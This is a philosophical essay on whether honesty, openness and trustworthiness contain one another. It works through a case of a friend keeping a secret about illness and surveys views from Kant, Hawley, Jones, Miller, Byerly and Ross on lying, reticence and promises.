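# Honesty, Openness and Trustworthiness: Whether One Contains Another, and What to Do When They Conflict

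## The three virtues and what it would mean for one to contain another

Honesty, openness and trustworthiness are character traits that concern what a person tells others and what others can count on that person to do. People often treat them as one trait. A reference letter, for example, may call someone "honest, open and trustworthy" as though that were a single compliment. Whether any of them contains another depends a good deal on how one defines them, and so does the advice for someone who values all three and finds that they conflict.

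Suppose Ben tells Ana in confidence that he is seriously ill, on the understanding that she won't tell anyone else. Later Cara, who is planning a project with Ben and doesn't know he is ill, asks Ana whether he is well. Ana could tell her about the illness. She could lie and say "yes, he's fine". She could say "I saw him at the gym on Sunday", which is true, and hope Cara takes it as a yes. Or she could suggest that Cara ask Ben.

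### What the three words mean

Honesty, in the working sense, means not lying and not intentionally misleading, judged by the speaker's own view of the facts. To lie is to assert what one believes to be false. To mislead is to cause a false belief on purpose by some other means, such as a true but incomplete statement. Ana's remark about the gym is therefore dishonest, although a narrower sense of honesty that rules out only lying would allow it. The philosopher Christian Miller first characterized honesty in much the same way, as a reliable disposition "to not distort the facts as the agent sees them" (quoted in Byerly 2022, *Intellectual Honesty and Intellectual Transparency*).

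If Ben's doctors have made a mistake and he is healthy, then "he's fine" is true, but Ana is still dishonest in saying it because she believes he is ill. If Ben were ill but had never confided in her, she might have told Cara the same thing in good faith and been honest but wrong. In *Honesty and the Truth*, Dougherty (2024) grants that we typically treat truth as neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty, but he argues against this "subjectivism" and for a more demanding notion.

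An essay from the John Templeton Foundation uses "honesty" in a much wider sense, contrasting it with cheating, stealing, promise-breaking, hypocrisy and self-deception as well as lying and misleading. In this sense, breaking a promise to Ben would count against Ana's honesty, even if she was truthful with Cara. Anyone who adopts this usage makes a large part of trustworthiness belong to honesty by definition, before considering any cases.

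Openness is a readiness to share what one knows, thinks or feels, including what nobody has asked for. On this working definition, an open Ana would have been ready to bring up Ben's illness herself. In a narrower sense, an open person doesn't hold back from people who ask, so Ana would be open if she answered Cara's question in full. In the widest sense, openness is an effort to share as much as possible, which might have Ana informing the whole project team. Byerly's related but more careful notion, intellectual transparency, is a tendency to share one's perspective faithfully with people on topics they are inquiring into, in order to improve their grasp of those topics. Because this definition requires faithfulness, someone who pours out half-invented stories about himself is open in the working sense but not transparent in Byerly's.

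Trustworthiness means being someone others can rely on to meet commitments to them. A commitment is a spoken or implied undertaking that entitles a person to count on you for something. Meeting commitments takes competence as well as good will. Ana may be devoted to Ben and still be a bad person to confide in if she lets secrets slip when she drinks. In a narrow sense, a trustworthy person is just someone others can count on to tell the truth, which is hardly distinct from being honest. In a wide sense, trustworthiness is a disposition to be trustworthy towards everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* takes this sense from Nancy Nyquist Potter, who calls it "full trustworthiness".

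Two philosophers give accounts of trustworthiness that are close to the working sense, but they differ in ways that affect Ana. Katherine Hawley, in *How to be trustworthy*, treats trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments. Many commitments are implicit and arise from conventions and mutual expectations, according to Metapsychology's review of the book, so Ana can be bound to keep Ben's confidence without having said "I promise." Karen Jones, in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, starts from dependence. She defines one person as trustworthy with respect to another, in some domain, if she is competent in that domain and would treat the fact that the other is counting on her as a compelling reason to act. A compelling reason is weaker than an overriding one, so a trustworthy person may still let you down, but only for an excusing reason.

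Ana never agreed to keep Cara informed about Ben's health, so on Hawley's account she does Cara no wrong by keeping quiet, unless friendship or work has created an implied commitment to tell. On Jones's account, if Cara is counting on Ana, that alone bears on whether Ana is trustworthy with respect to Cara. Hawley also holds that asserting something involves promising to speak truthfully, so even on her account Ana both makes and breaks a commitment to Cara when she says "he's fine."

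### The nested picture

Many people picture these virtues as nested circles, with openness inside honesty and honesty inside trustworthiness. On this view, being open is one way of being honest, and being honest is one way of being trustworthy.

This picture is understandable, because honest people are often frank and frank people are often trusted. Someone who says the same thing to everyone has fewer stories to keep straight, and is perhaps less likely to believe a convenient one. If someone volunteers criticism, you have more reason to believe their praise. And if most of the open people you know are also honest and dependable, you may never have needed to distinguish the three.

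But it matters for Ana, because if she thinks of openness as part of honesty, keeping anything from Cara will feel to her like a small dishonesty. She will then defend her habit of telling people things with the conviction she rightly has about not lying. She will overlook the honest option of reticence, which is leaving something unsaid without trying to create a false belief about it.

One property contains another when every case of the second is also a case of the first, so a single counterexample, even a rare one, refutes a claim of containment. The observations that support the picture show only what often happens, which is not enough to establish containment. Suppose Ana tells Cara all about Ben's illness. She says only what she believes, misleads nobody and holds nothing back, so her act is open and honest on the working definitions. But she has broken Ben's confidence, so it is not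 trustworthy. Trustworthiness therefore contains neither openness nor honesty. If ninety-nine honest acts in a hundred were trustworthy, that would be a good reason to expect honest people to be trustworthy, but trustworthiness still would not contain honesty.

A defender of the picture can reply by changing the definitions. If trustworthiness only means being someone others can count on for the truth, Ana's disclosure did not violate it. If honesty includes keeping one's word, as it does in the Templeton essay's wide sense, the disclosure was not fully honest. Both replies are legitimate, but each saves the claim by changing what it means. A claim that one of these virtues contains another therefore means little until the speaker says which sense they are using.

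Refuting containment in one direction also leaves the other direction open. With three properties there are six claims to test:

| The claim in words | In terms of containment | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty requires openness | Openness contains honesty | An honest act that is not open |
| Openness requires honesty | Honesty contains openness | An open act that is dishonest |
| Trustworthiness requires honesty | Honesty contains trustworthiness | A trustworthy act that is dishonest |
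| Honesty is enough for trustworthiness | Trustworthiness contains honesty | An honest act that is untrustworthy |
| Trustworthiness requires openness | Openness contains trustworthiness | A trustworthy act that is not open |
| Openness is enough for trustworthiness | Trustworthiness contains openness | An open act that is untrustworthy |

### An inversion

The third and fourth rows of the table are the easiest to confuse, because English speakers can express either claim by saying that trustworthiness "includes" honesty. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *How to trust intelligently* (2013), describes trust as well placed where the other party is "reliable, competent and honest", and so trustworthy. Readers may naturally take this to mean that honesty is a part of trustworthiness, and draw a small circle for honesty inside a large one for trustworthiness.

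That drawing is backwards, because each condition added to a definition leaves fewer cases that satisfy it. If we apply O'Neill's conditions to acts, the set of trustworthy acts, T, contains only the acts that are reliable (R), competent (C) and honest (H). So T = R ∩ C ∩ H, and the trustworthy acts are a subset of the honest ones (T ⊆ H). Similarly, the definition of a square adds equal sides to the definition of a rectangle, so only some rectangles are squares.

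So two people can agree that trustworthiness includes honesty when one means that a person must be honest to be trustworthy and the other means that being honest is enough. If both were right, honesty and trustworthiness would apply to exactly the same cases. Ana's disclosure to Cara refutes the view that honesty is sufficient, but not the view that it is necessary. A counterexample to the latter would be an act that is trustworthy but dishonest, and the obvious candidate is a lie that protects Ben's secret. No such lie could be trustworthy on O'Neill's definition. It is at least arguable that one could be on the working definition, since Ana had committed to keeping Ben's illness to herself.

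### Failing to nest is not the same as conflicting

Being tall and being left-handed overlap, but neither contains the other, since some tall people are right-handed and some left-handed people are short. The two don't conflict either, because plenty of people are both and neither trait gets in the way of the other.

Two virtues conflict when no available act meets the demands of both. Conflict depends on the options a person has at a particular moment, whereas containment concerns all cases. Ana's honesty and her trustworthiness towards Ben do not conflict if she can give a reply that neither deceives Cara nor reveals what Ben asked her not to pass on. "You'd better ask Ben" may be such a reply, depending on what Cara infers from it. Openness does conflict with trustworthiness on this topic, because an open person would share with Cara exactly what Ben asked Ana to keep private.

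How one defines the virtues also affects where a conflict arises. Suppose Cara presses so hard that only a lie would keep the secret. If trustworthiness requires honesty, a situation with no act that is both honest and trustworthy has no trustworthy act at all. Someone who accepts O'Neill's definition should therefore say that Ana has no trustworthy option, though she may still have an honest one. On Hawley's account, the conflict is within trustworthiness itself, because Ana is committed to Ben to keep silent and, as soon as she asserts anything, committed to Cara to be truthful.

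Jones thinks that only trustworthiness has this liability. She argues that it makes sense to say trustworthiness can require us to let down someone who is counting on us, but not to say honesty can require a lie. Her example is a spy who has infiltrated the command of a genocidal enemy and can be trustworthy to the liberation army only by being untrustworthy to the people she has infiltrated. Jones concludes that trustworthiness is not strictly a virtue at all. Even without accepting that conclusion, one can accept that calling someone trustworthy is incomplete until we know to whom and for what.

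### Acts, people and reputations

The discussion so far has been about single acts, but virtues belong to people. In *The Neglected Virtue*, an interview in Orbiter, Miller stresses that a virtue is a disposition, "not a one-off action", and that an honest person is honest in the courtroom, at the bar, at the office and at home. Ana would not become a dishonest person by telling one lie for Ben, or a trustworthy one by keeping one secret.

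The claim that every honest act is trustworthy and the claim that every honest person is trustworthy need separate counterexamples. Ana's disclosure is a counterexample to the claim about acts. For the claim about people, we need someone who is reliably honest but reliably lets others down. Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, half seriously offers herself. She lists unanswered emails, overdue referee reports, an unwritten conference paper and summer outings promised to her children. She thinks many of us are untrustworthy in this way much more often than through deliberate dishonesty. People like this can still be honest, because they can mean every promise when they make it.

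Motives complicate the comparison further. On Miller's full account, as Byerly reports it, an honest person must have good reasons for not distorting the facts. On the account in Hawley's chapter *Trustworthiness*, someone can be trustworthy whatever their motives for fulfilling their commitments. A shopkeeper who never cheats or misleads customers, but only because he fears losing trade, always acts honestly. He lacks the virtue of honesty by Miller's standard but may still be entirely trustworthy by Hawley's. Jones would probably say he has neither virtue, since on her view a self-interested person is tracking his own advantage, and his customers' dependence on him matters to him only as a sign of it.

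The nested picture also blurs the difference between being trustworthy, which is a property of a person, and being trusted, which depends on other people's attitudes, as frank people often are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that trust can be justified, in the sense of resting on good evidence, even when its object does not deserve it. O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, mentions the people who placed their savings with Bernard Madoff, the financier who stole them. Jones points out that stereotype and prejudice can also stop people from trusting someone who would never have let them down. If Ana tells Cara about Ben's illness, Cara may well trust her more, and Ben, if he hears of it, will trust her less. Neither reaction settles how trustworthy Ana is, although Ben's is better informed.

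## Testing whether honesty requires openness

In August 1791 Maria von Herbert, a young Austrian who had studied Immanuel Kant's philosophy closely, wrote to him for help. She had hidden something from the man she loved, in what she called "a long drawn out lie", and when she told him, his love vanished. He offered her friendship, which gave her little comfort. She wrote that she would have ended her life if Kant's work hadn't convinced her that suicide was wrong, but that his moral philosophy hadn't otherwise helped her at all.

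In the reply to Herbert that he drafted in the spring of 1792, Kant wrote about the difference between keeping quiet and lying. He did not mention suicide, as Rae Langton (1992) points out in *Duty and Desolation*. He said that love and friendship ideally involve complete sharing, but that we can't expect it of people, because everyone fears that others would despise them if they revealed everything. He called this reticence "very different from dishonesty". The honest but reticent man says what is true without telling the whole truth, while the dishonest man says something he knows to be false.

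If Kant is right, honesty does not require openness, since his reticent man is honest without being open. Kant apparently saw himself in much the same way. *Kant on Lies, Candour and Reticence* (Mahon, 2003) quotes a 1766 letter in which he told the philosopher Moses Mendelssohn that he was convinced of many things he would never have the courage to say, but that he would never say anything he did not believe. But the paper also cites a report that he once got out of an unwelcome invitation by pretending to have another, and that this troubled his conscience in his last years. He could have been both reticent and honest by declining without giving a reason.

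Kant's strict ban on lying does not imply an equally strict duty to tell the truth, because someone can obey the ban by saying nothing. Many people have inferred such a duty from it, as Anderson-Gold (2011) observes in *Privacy, Respect and the Virtues of Reticence in Kant*. It is also unclear what a duty to tell the whole truth would require. The philosopher Mark Kingwell, whom Mahon quotes, asks whether it would mean saying everything he knew, everything he could remember or everything relevant, and suspects that we always rely on guidelines specific to the situation. If openness means sharing as much as possible, and honesty requires openness, then everyone is dishonest in every conversation. It is more plausible that an honest person shares whatever is relevant to the person she is talking to.

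Kant's contrast leaves out the person who says something true but incomplete in order to mislead. Ana's remark to Cara that she saw Ben at the gym on Sunday fits Kant's description of honest reticence, but it is dishonest in the working sense. Kant's letter therefore settles whether honesty requires openness only if honesty means not lying.

### Whether silence can deceive a friend

Langton argues that Kant's own principles give him no reason to treat lying and reticence so differently. She starts from his rule that we must never treat people merely as means. On her reading, I treat someone merely as a means when I make it impossible for them to agree to what I am really doing with them. Kant's example is a man who borrows money he does not intend to repay. The lender agrees to a loan, but he is actually giving his money away, and he never had the chance to agree to that.

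Langton then imagines baking a cake with her friend Dora while secretly planning to use it to seduce Dora's boyfriend, Otto. Dora is happy to bake a cake, but she can't agree to help with the seduction because she doesn't know about it. Langton doesn't need to lie, and a lie would probably work less well than silence, because Dora would become suspicious if Langton told her, unprompted, that she had no interest in Otto. Langton also mentions the Devil, who quotes scripture accurately when he tempts Jesus. She concludes that what matters is whether we use speech to manage people as though they were things, and whether we deceive them.

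This bears on Herbert's case because it isn't clear that she ever lied. In a second letter, written in January 1793, she described what she had done as "a sin of keeping something back" out of consideration for the friendship. *A case study*, Langton's selection of the correspondence, includes a letter in which J. B. Erhard told Kant that Herbert had told a new lover about an earlier one. Langton supposes that the new man had thought he was courting a woman with no such past. If so, he was doing something he had not chosen to do, whether Herbert had denied the affair or simply not mentioned it.

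The cake example shows that some reticence is dishonest. If we object to lies because they deceive, we should object to Langton's silence towards Dora for the same reason. But honesty requires openness only if all reticence is dishonest, which Langton herself is unlikely to believe. She cites with approval Kant's view that we have a duty to keep other people's faults to ourselves, and she presumably doesn't think that someone who declines to gossip deceives everyone they might have gossiped to.

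In *Kant and Maria von Herbert* (2006), a reply to Langton, James Mahon argues that lying is necessarily deceptive but reticence is not, because we can let someone remain ignorant of something without deceiving them. He adds that doing so may be permissible. (He presumably means that every lie aims to deceive, since a lie that nobody believes deceives no one.) Suppose Ana has a neighbour who has never thought about Ben's health. If Ana doesn't mention his illness, she is honest but not open, because her neighbour is left with no belief about it rather than a false one.

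Langton and Mahon can both be right about whether honesty contains openness. They disagree about whether the difference between lying and reticence matters morally in itself. If every lie aims to deceive and only some silences do, there is a principled difference between lying and reticence in general, but there may be none between a lie and a silence meant to deceive.

A silence that leaves a false belief in place is harder to judge. Suppose Dora's flatmate has found out about the plan but says nothing. Dora goes on believing that the cake is innocent, but the flatmate didn't cause that belief, so on the working definition he hasn't misled her. We might still think he has let her down. Geertje Bol takes a similar view of Herbert. In *Themes in von Herbert's letters to Kant*, Bol (2020) argues that Herbert's "prolonged lie" was not a vice. In the abstract of a talk, Bol rejects Mahon's view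 that Herbert was deceptively reticent and calls her distrustfully reticent instead. Bol suggests that such reticence would normally be prudent but was perhaps wrong in a close friendship.

If Bol is right, Herbert may have failed as a friend without failing to be honest. Kant similarly describes complete sharing as a demand of ideal friendship. Although Herbert wrote of "the honesty friendship demands", and many people would use the word as she did, it seems better to say that close relationships call for openness as well as honesty. We owe honesty to strangers too, but few people think we owe them an account of our past lovers.

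### When an omission becomes misleading

Miller treats honesty as a reliable disposition not to distort the facts as one sees them, and this account helps with cases like these. On his view, a person distorts the facts by representing things as being one way while taking them to be another. The person must intend the distortion but need not consciously plan it, since favouring it at some level is enough. In Wake Forest University's *Here's the truth honesty is getting harder* (2026), he applies the idea as widely as the Templeton essay does.

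In *Honesty*, a chapter of *The Excellent Mind*, King (2021) adapts this account to intellectual honesty. According to Byerly, King's intellectually honest person is disposed to express the truth as she sees it and to avoid intentionally distorting it, because she reveres the truth and thinks it valuable. A morally honest person may have other motives, such as kindness or respect for the people she is talking to.

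Both philosophers discuss people who mislead by leaving something out. In Miller's example, a wife asks her husband where he was last night. He truthfully says he was at the bar with the guys but leaves out that he then went home with another woman. In King's example, a student called Dave hasn't done the required reading and bluffs by not saying so, which leads his professor and classmates to think he has.

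These omissions work because people infer more from what we say than our words strictly mean. Philosophers call this extra meaning an implicature. If you ask someone where they were last night and they name one place, you will normally assume that they have told you about the whole night. In a class where everyone is supposed to have done the reading, people take a student's silence to mean that he has done it, though they would infer nothing from his silence on a bus.

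An omission misleads, then, when the listener takes it as a sign of something that the speaker believes to be false, and the speaker wants this to happen. Byerly varies the examples in ways that show how much depends on what the speaker wants:

| What the person does | What others are likely to infer | What he wants | Dishonest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The husband mentions only the bar | He came straight home | His wife to believe that | Yes |
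| Dave keeps quiet about the reading | He has done it | The class to believe that | Yes |
| Another student keeps quiet without realizing what his silence suggests | He has done the reading | Nothing in particular | Probably not |
| The wife asks directly about another woman, and the husband walks off in silence to mislead her | Possibly the truth | His wife not to find out | Yes, according to Miller |
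| The husband walks off in silence because he doesn't care what she believes | Possibly the truth | Nothing in particular | Apparently not |

Miller's verdict on the husband who walks off is more doubtful than his verdict on the half-truth about the bar. If the husband hopes his wife will take his silence to mean that nothing happened, he is trying to mislead her, but she is unlikely to take it that way. The last case in the table is odder still, because the indifferent husband treats his wife with contempt but doesn't seem to be dishonest on Miller's account. Anyone who thinks he should count as dishonest may be confusing honesty with other virtues he lacks.

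Honesty sometimes requires people to volunteer things. Dave ought to say that he hasn't done the reading, although nobody has asked him. Miller calls the relevant part of honesty forthrightness, a disposition to give people enough of the relevant facts to avoid misleading them. He distinguishes it from frankness, which means sharing more than one has to without oversharing, and says one can "fail to be frank while still being honest". This fits his suggestion that honesty is a kind of justice, which gives people the information they have a right to. On this view, Ana has to tell Cara about Ben's illness only if her silence would mislead Cara and Cara has a right to know, whereas openness in the working sense involves sharing much more than that.

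### Honesty and transparency

Byerly finds four possible differences between intellectual transparency, his notion of faithfully sharing one's perspective to help other people's inquiries, and these accounts of honesty.

Honesty, at least in Miller's account, is mainly a matter of avoiding distortion, whereas a transparent person helps others to understand. She would care whether the wife in Miller's example learned the truth. King's definition of honesty does mention expressing the truth, but Byerly suspects that this may add little, because all of King's examples of dishonesty involve distorting the truth.

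Transparency also covers more than honesty does. Honesty mainly concerns false beliefs, whereas a transparent person shares her arguments, questions, objections and degree of confidence, even on matters where she has no view of her own. Suppose Cara wants to know whether a supplier is reliable. Ana hasn't made up her mind, but she knows of one good argument that it isn't. She could honestly say, "I haven't made up my mind." If she were transparent, she would also pass on the argument, without trying to persuade Cara either way. She probably wouldn't bother if she thought Cara had already heard it, because she would be trying to improve Cara's thinking rather than display her own.

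Sharing a perspective also takes skill. One has to know what one thinks and be able to express it, for example by distinguishing "I believe it's false" from "I don't believe it's true". Neither Miller nor King clearly requires this skill of honest people. Someone who misunderstands her own view, or who doesn't notice what her words suggest, isn't distorting anything on purpose.

The remaining difference is whether what matters is the truth of what one says or its effect on the listener. Miller describes a case in which A knows that B tends to believe the opposite of whatever A seems to think, so A tells B something false to get B to believe the truth. Miller counts this as dishonest. Aquinas would have agreed, since he thought that intending to say something false was enough for a lie and that the intention to deceive was only "a kind of finishing touch", as Mahon notes. But Byerly thinks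 that transparency could incline A to say the false thing, because B would be better informed. For the same reason, a transparent teacher would be less reluctant to give beginners a useful simplification that isn't strictly true.

Byerly argues that intellectual honesty, properly understood, shouldn't differ from transparency in skill or in concern for the listener. He says an intellectual virtue aims at goods such as knowledge, not at true sentences for their own sake, and it is hard to see how someone could excel at communicating without being skilled at it. That leaves positivity and breadth, which he suggests are two aspects of a single difference. Perhaps we typically owe it to people to share what we think only when doing so would determine whether they believe something true or something false, and sharing more than that is generous.

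Byerly then asks whether someone who shares more than she owes is thereby more honest. If so, transparency is an exceptional or ideal form of honesty, which fits the way people call someone "very honest" for revealing things she could have kept to herself. If not, transparency is a separate virtue, and Byerly argues that it is then the more "cardinal" of the two, because the reasons for being transparent explain the reasons for being honest. An honest and transparent person who was asked why it matters that we don't deceive people would probably say, in the end, that it matters how well other people understand things.

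Byerly considers the objection that honesty also rules out deceiving oneself, whereas transparency concerns only other people and so can't explain all of honesty. He replies that people can perhaps be transparent with themselves too, or that avoiding self-deception may belong to other virtues, such as humility. A more worrying objection is that a negotiator may refuse to lie to a rival without any wish to improve his understanding. She thinks he has a right not to be deceived, and if Miller is correct that honesty is a kind of justice, that may be her only reason.

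Neither of Byerly's conclusions implies that an honest person has to be open. If transparency is ideal honesty, most honest people fall short of it but are still honest. If it is a separate virtue, one can be honest without it. His second conclusion comes close to the nested picture, because he compares honesty to magnificence, which is generosity on a grand scale, and every magnificent gift is also a generous one. The comparison works for Dave, who has to speak up to be honest, but not for Ana if she tells Cara that she would rather not talk about Ben. Ana is being honest, provided that she isn't trying to mislead Cara, but she has shared almost nothing.

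### Being open without being honest

The converse claim is that openness requires honesty. Suppose Dan tells anyone who will listen about his divorce, his debts and his fights with his boss, but exaggerates the stories. His boss did shout at him, but he also says she threw a stapler, which she didn't. Dan is lying, because he wants people to believe him. If everyone took his stories as a performance, he wouldn't be asserting anything. But he is also about as open as people get, because he volunteers many true things that most of us would hide.

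Dan is a counterexample if openness means unguarded sharing. He is also one under the working definition, because he is certainly ready to share what he knows, thinks and feels. Inventing the stapler isn't itself an instance of openness, since the stapler isn't something he knows, but the conversation as a whole is both open and dishonest.

He is not a counterexample if openness means faithful sharing, as Byerly's transparency does, because an open person in this sense has to be honest. But "faithfully" must then apply to the overall impression a person gives and not just to each statement. Dan might tell a new girlfriend all about his first marriage, truthfully and in detail, so that she won't think to ask whether there was a second. He would be misleading her, even though he volunteered every statement and each was accurate. "Faithfully" must also rule out the trick that A plays on B, because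 A asserts something he believes to be false, which is a lie however much B benefits. Byerly's remark that transparency might favour the trick is therefore hard to reconcile with his own definition.

### A more demanding ideal

Some people think we should aim for more than not lying and not misleading. *Deep Honesty*, an essay by three anonymous writers on an internet forum, describes "shallow honesty" as the habit of not saying things you know to be false. Deep honesty means explaining what you believe and trusting people to respond as they see fit, instead of choosing your words to bring about a particular reaction.

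Some of their examples of shallow honesty are dishonest in the working sense. In one, a person mentions his modest car so that people will think well of him, but not how much he spends on luxuries. In another, a traveller tells a border official that he has come to "see some friends" when he is also going to a conference. If he means the official to take this as a full answer, he is doing what the husband did with the bar. In other examples, deep honesty clearly requires more than honesty in the working sense. A selector who rejects an applicant with a note saying that the programme was very competitive may not be misleading him about anything, but a deeply honest selector would tell him what his weaknesses were.

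The writers' reasons are mostly practical. Other people know things you don't, so a manager who hears about a problem early may know a way around it. People can also rely on what you tell them without working out what you were trying to achieve. And if you always choose the words you expect to have the best effects, you are likely to choose words whose effects you have overestimated, much as the winner of an auction tends to have overestimated what the object is worth (the "winner's curse"). You may never find out, because people who notice that you are managing them have little reason to tell you.

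These are arguments rather than findings, and the writers admit that they are probably a bit biased. The winner's curse point is the most interesting because it should appeal even to someone who judges every statement by its consequences. It is weaker when the consequences are easy to foresee, as they are when Ana considers how Ben would feel if she told Cara.

Even this ideal does not require people to be open about everything. The writers say that a supermarket cashier who asks how you are shouldn't get the answer you would give a therapist, and that it is reasonable not to help people who want information so they can do harm. They distinguish active deep honesty, which means trying to share whatever the listener would most want to know, from passive deep honesty, which only means not trying to persuade the listener of something. A person can be passively honest while saying very little.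 They suggest telling people when you are avoiding a topic.

They do set a higher standard in one respect. On the working definition, Ana misleads Cara only if she causes a false belief on purpose. The writers think it isn't deeply honest to knowingly let someone draw an important false conclusion, at least without warning them. Suppose Ana suggests that Cara ask Ben how he is, and sees Cara conclude from Ana's relaxed tone that he is fine. If Ana didn't intend this, she has still been honest. To be deeply honest, she would have to correct Cara or at least warn her, and that may be hard to do without giving away Ben's secret.

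One commenter on the essay couldn't see how deep honesty with so many exceptions differed from ordinary honesty with a little candour when convenient. This is a fair complaint about the advice to share more, since the exceptions cover most situations where sharing is difficult, but it is less fair to the advice not to steer people, which applies even when you say almost nothing. Another commenter pointed out that funding applicants who are frank about their weaknesses will lose to more confident ones unless funders reward frankness. The writers accept that deep honesty is risky, and one of them was taken aside for questioning at the border after mentioning a conference.

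Someone could still insist that honesty is deep honesty. According to a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog, if honesty has very extensive requirements, it might be a failure of honesty not to volunteer relevant information that you know someone would find useful. Honesty would then require openness, at least about useful things. But Ana would also be dishonest towards Cara just by keeping Ben's confidence, and a doctor would be dishonest towards her patients' employers by not telling them that the patients were ill.

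## Testing whether trustworthiness and honesty contain each other

Ana can keep quiet about Ben's illness without being dishonest, but it is less clear whether she can lie about it without being untrustworthy. She promised Ben she would keep quiet and never promised to tell Cara anything about him. If trustworthiness means meeting commitments, a lie to Cara that protects Ben may seem trustworthy. Several philosophers would reply that Ana did promise Cara something simply by speaking to her.

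### Lies as broken promises

In *The Right and the Good*, the moral philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) sorts duties by what gives rise to them. He calls duties that come from promises duties of fidelity. He includes the duty not to lie, because he thinks that entering into a conversation, "at any rate by civilized men", involves an implicit promise not to lie. Someone who publishes a book as history also implicitly promises not to make it up. According to *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, a paper defending Ross, he thinks the duty not to lie also rests on the duty not to harm people, but gets much of its force from the implicit promise.

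Charles Fried attaches the promise to each assertion rather than to the conversation. In a passage Mahon quotes, Fried calls an assertion "a kind of very general promise" that the statement is true. Mahon explains in *Contemporary Approaches to the Philosophy of Lying* that, for Fried, a speaker invites the listener to believe a statement on faith more than on evidence. If Ana tells Cara that Ben is fine, Cara has to take her word for it, whereas she could judge for herself if Ana showed her a recent photo of him looking well.

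Hawley's similar view of assertion, combined with her account of trustworthiness, gives an argument that trustworthiness requires at least part of honesty:

1. To assert something to a person is to promise that person the truth.
2. Someone who lies breaks that promise.
3. A trustworthy person avoids unfulfilled commitments, including broken promises.
4. So a trustworthy person doesn't lie.

A good deal depends on what exactly the speaker promises. Ross writes of an undertaking not to lie. Fried's promise is that the statement is true, and in her chapter *Telling* Hawley says that the promise is to utter the truth, not merely to be sincere or to do one's best. These promises come apart when Ana is mistaken about Ben:

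| What Ana tells Cara | If she promised not to lie | If she promised to utter the truth |
|---|---|---|
| "He's fine", knowing that Ben is ill | She breaks her promise | She breaks her promise |
| "He's fine", believing that Ben is ill, when his doctors have made a mistake | She breaks her promise | She keeps it by luck |
| "He's fine", in good faith, when Ben is ill and hasn't told her | She keeps her promise | She breaks it by mistake |
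| "I saw him at the gym on Sunday", which is true, hoping to mislead | She keeps her promise | She keeps her promise |

The lucky lie is awkward for the argument. If Ana promised to tell the truth and what she said was true, she has no unfulfilled commitment to Cara, but we would hardly call her trustworthy. Hawley thinks norms of sincerity as well as competence govern assertion, so she can still say that Ana did something wrong. But then Ana's fault is insincerity rather than a broken promise. The argument is safer as a claim about people than about single acts, since anyone who lies regularly will usually say something false.

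The gym remark is a bigger problem, because it is dishonest in the working sense and breaks neither promise. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, whose definition of lying Fried was responding to, say that lying, unlike other kinds of deception, is "essentially a breach of faith". Sam Berstler, in *What's the Good of Language?*, makes a similar distinction without relying on a promise. Berstler argues that the meanings of words depend on a convention of truthfulness, and that a liar who benefits from the convention without conforming to it acts unfairly. Someone who misleads with a true statement does conform to it. If Berstler is right, we can object to Ana's lie without supposing that she promised Cara anything, and the argument loses its first step.

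So the argument shows at most that trustworthiness rules out lying. Trustworthiness rules out misleading as well only if there is a further commitment not to mislead. If Hawley is right that commitments can arise from mutual expectations, there often is one. Ana and Cara are friends, and friends generally expect more of each other than literal truth, though two people haggling over a used car may not. *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* also gives a broader version of Ross's undertaking, in which we agree to use language to convey our real opinions. Ana's gym remark arguably breaks that agreement, because she uses a true sentence to convey an opinion she doesn't hold.

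Ross's undertaking also has gaps. According to the same paper, a habitual liar's behaviour shows that she refuses to be bound by it, which releases other people from it, and it doesn't exist between a speaker and members of a society whose practices she knows nothing about. Suppose Ana lies to a habitual liar about where she parked her car. Ana is dishonest, but on Ross's view she has broken no promise. If this is right, a person could keep all her commitments and still sometimes be dishonest. Fried and Hawley can avoid this result by saying that every assertion carries a promise, no matter who hears it.

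The paper's other example is the card game Cheat, in which players try to get away with false claims about the cards they put down. The paper treats these claims as lies that aren't wrong. One could equally say that the players aren't asserting anything. In that case they aren't lying, and the game is no evidence about whether trustworthy people can be dishonest.

### When promises conflict

Marcus Singer objects to the view that lying is wrong because it breaks a promise. On that view, lying is always wrong only if breaking a promise is always wrong, which he finds even less plausible. In a passage that Mahon quotes, Singer says that two truths can't conflict but two promises can, because it may be impossible to keep both. For example, someone who promises to meet both Ben and Cara at noon, in different towns, will have to break one of the promises. Singer adds that two honest assertions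 can also conflict, since honest people may be mistaken.

Singer objects to the view that lying is always wrong. His objection is weaker against the claim that trustworthiness requires not lying. Ross thinks it can be right to break a promise, for example when keeping a trivial appointment with a friend would mean failing to prevent a serious accident. The promise is still broken, though. Similarly, if Ana lies to Cara for an excellent reason, she may have done the right thing, but she hasn't given Cara the truth that Cara was entitled to expect from her.

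Singer's point does matter for Hawley's account, on which Ana's commitments to Ben and to Cara can conflict. But Ana promises Cara nothing until she asserts something, so she breaks no promise to Cara by staying silent, unless they both understand her silence as a signal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, an omission isn't normally a lie, but a silence can be one if people have agreed beforehand that it will stand for a statement. If Ana had told Cara, "I'll ring by six if there's anything wrong with Ben", not ringing would amount to saying that he was fine.

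Ana would have a harder time if she had promised Ben to lie, say by agreeing when he asked, "If Cara asks, tell her I'm fine". Colin McGinn argues in *The Virtuous Lie* that a promise to lie binds us much as other promises do. He imagines a society in which a disease has marked people's faces and everyone has promised, perhaps only implicitly, not to remark on it. He thinks people there would have a duty to keep up the pretence even if the truth would be slightly better for them in the long run, but not if lying had dire consequences. If McGinn is right, Ana can now keep her word to Ben only by lying to Cara.

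### Trustworthy to whom, and for what

Suppose Ana does lie. Ben relied on her to say he was fine, and she did. Cara relied on her for the truth and didn't get it. Whether the lie was trustworthy depends on whether we mean towards Ben or towards Cara.

It helps to treat trustworthiness as a relation with three places: a person A is trustworthy towards a person B with respect to a task X. Ana is trustworthy towards Ben with respect to protecting his secret, and untrustworthy towards Cara with respect to telling her the truth. Someone is trustworthy towards everyone only if she is trustworthy towards each person with respect to everything she has committed herself to do for them. The claim that trustworthiness requires not lying then has two readings:

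- *Trustworthiness towards everyone requires not lying.* This holds if every assertion carries a promise to the listener, setting aside lucky lies. Whoever Ana lies to is someone whose trust she has failed to deserve.
- *Trustworthiness towards a particular person requires not lying.* This fails, because Ana can lie to Cara in order to keep faith with Ben.

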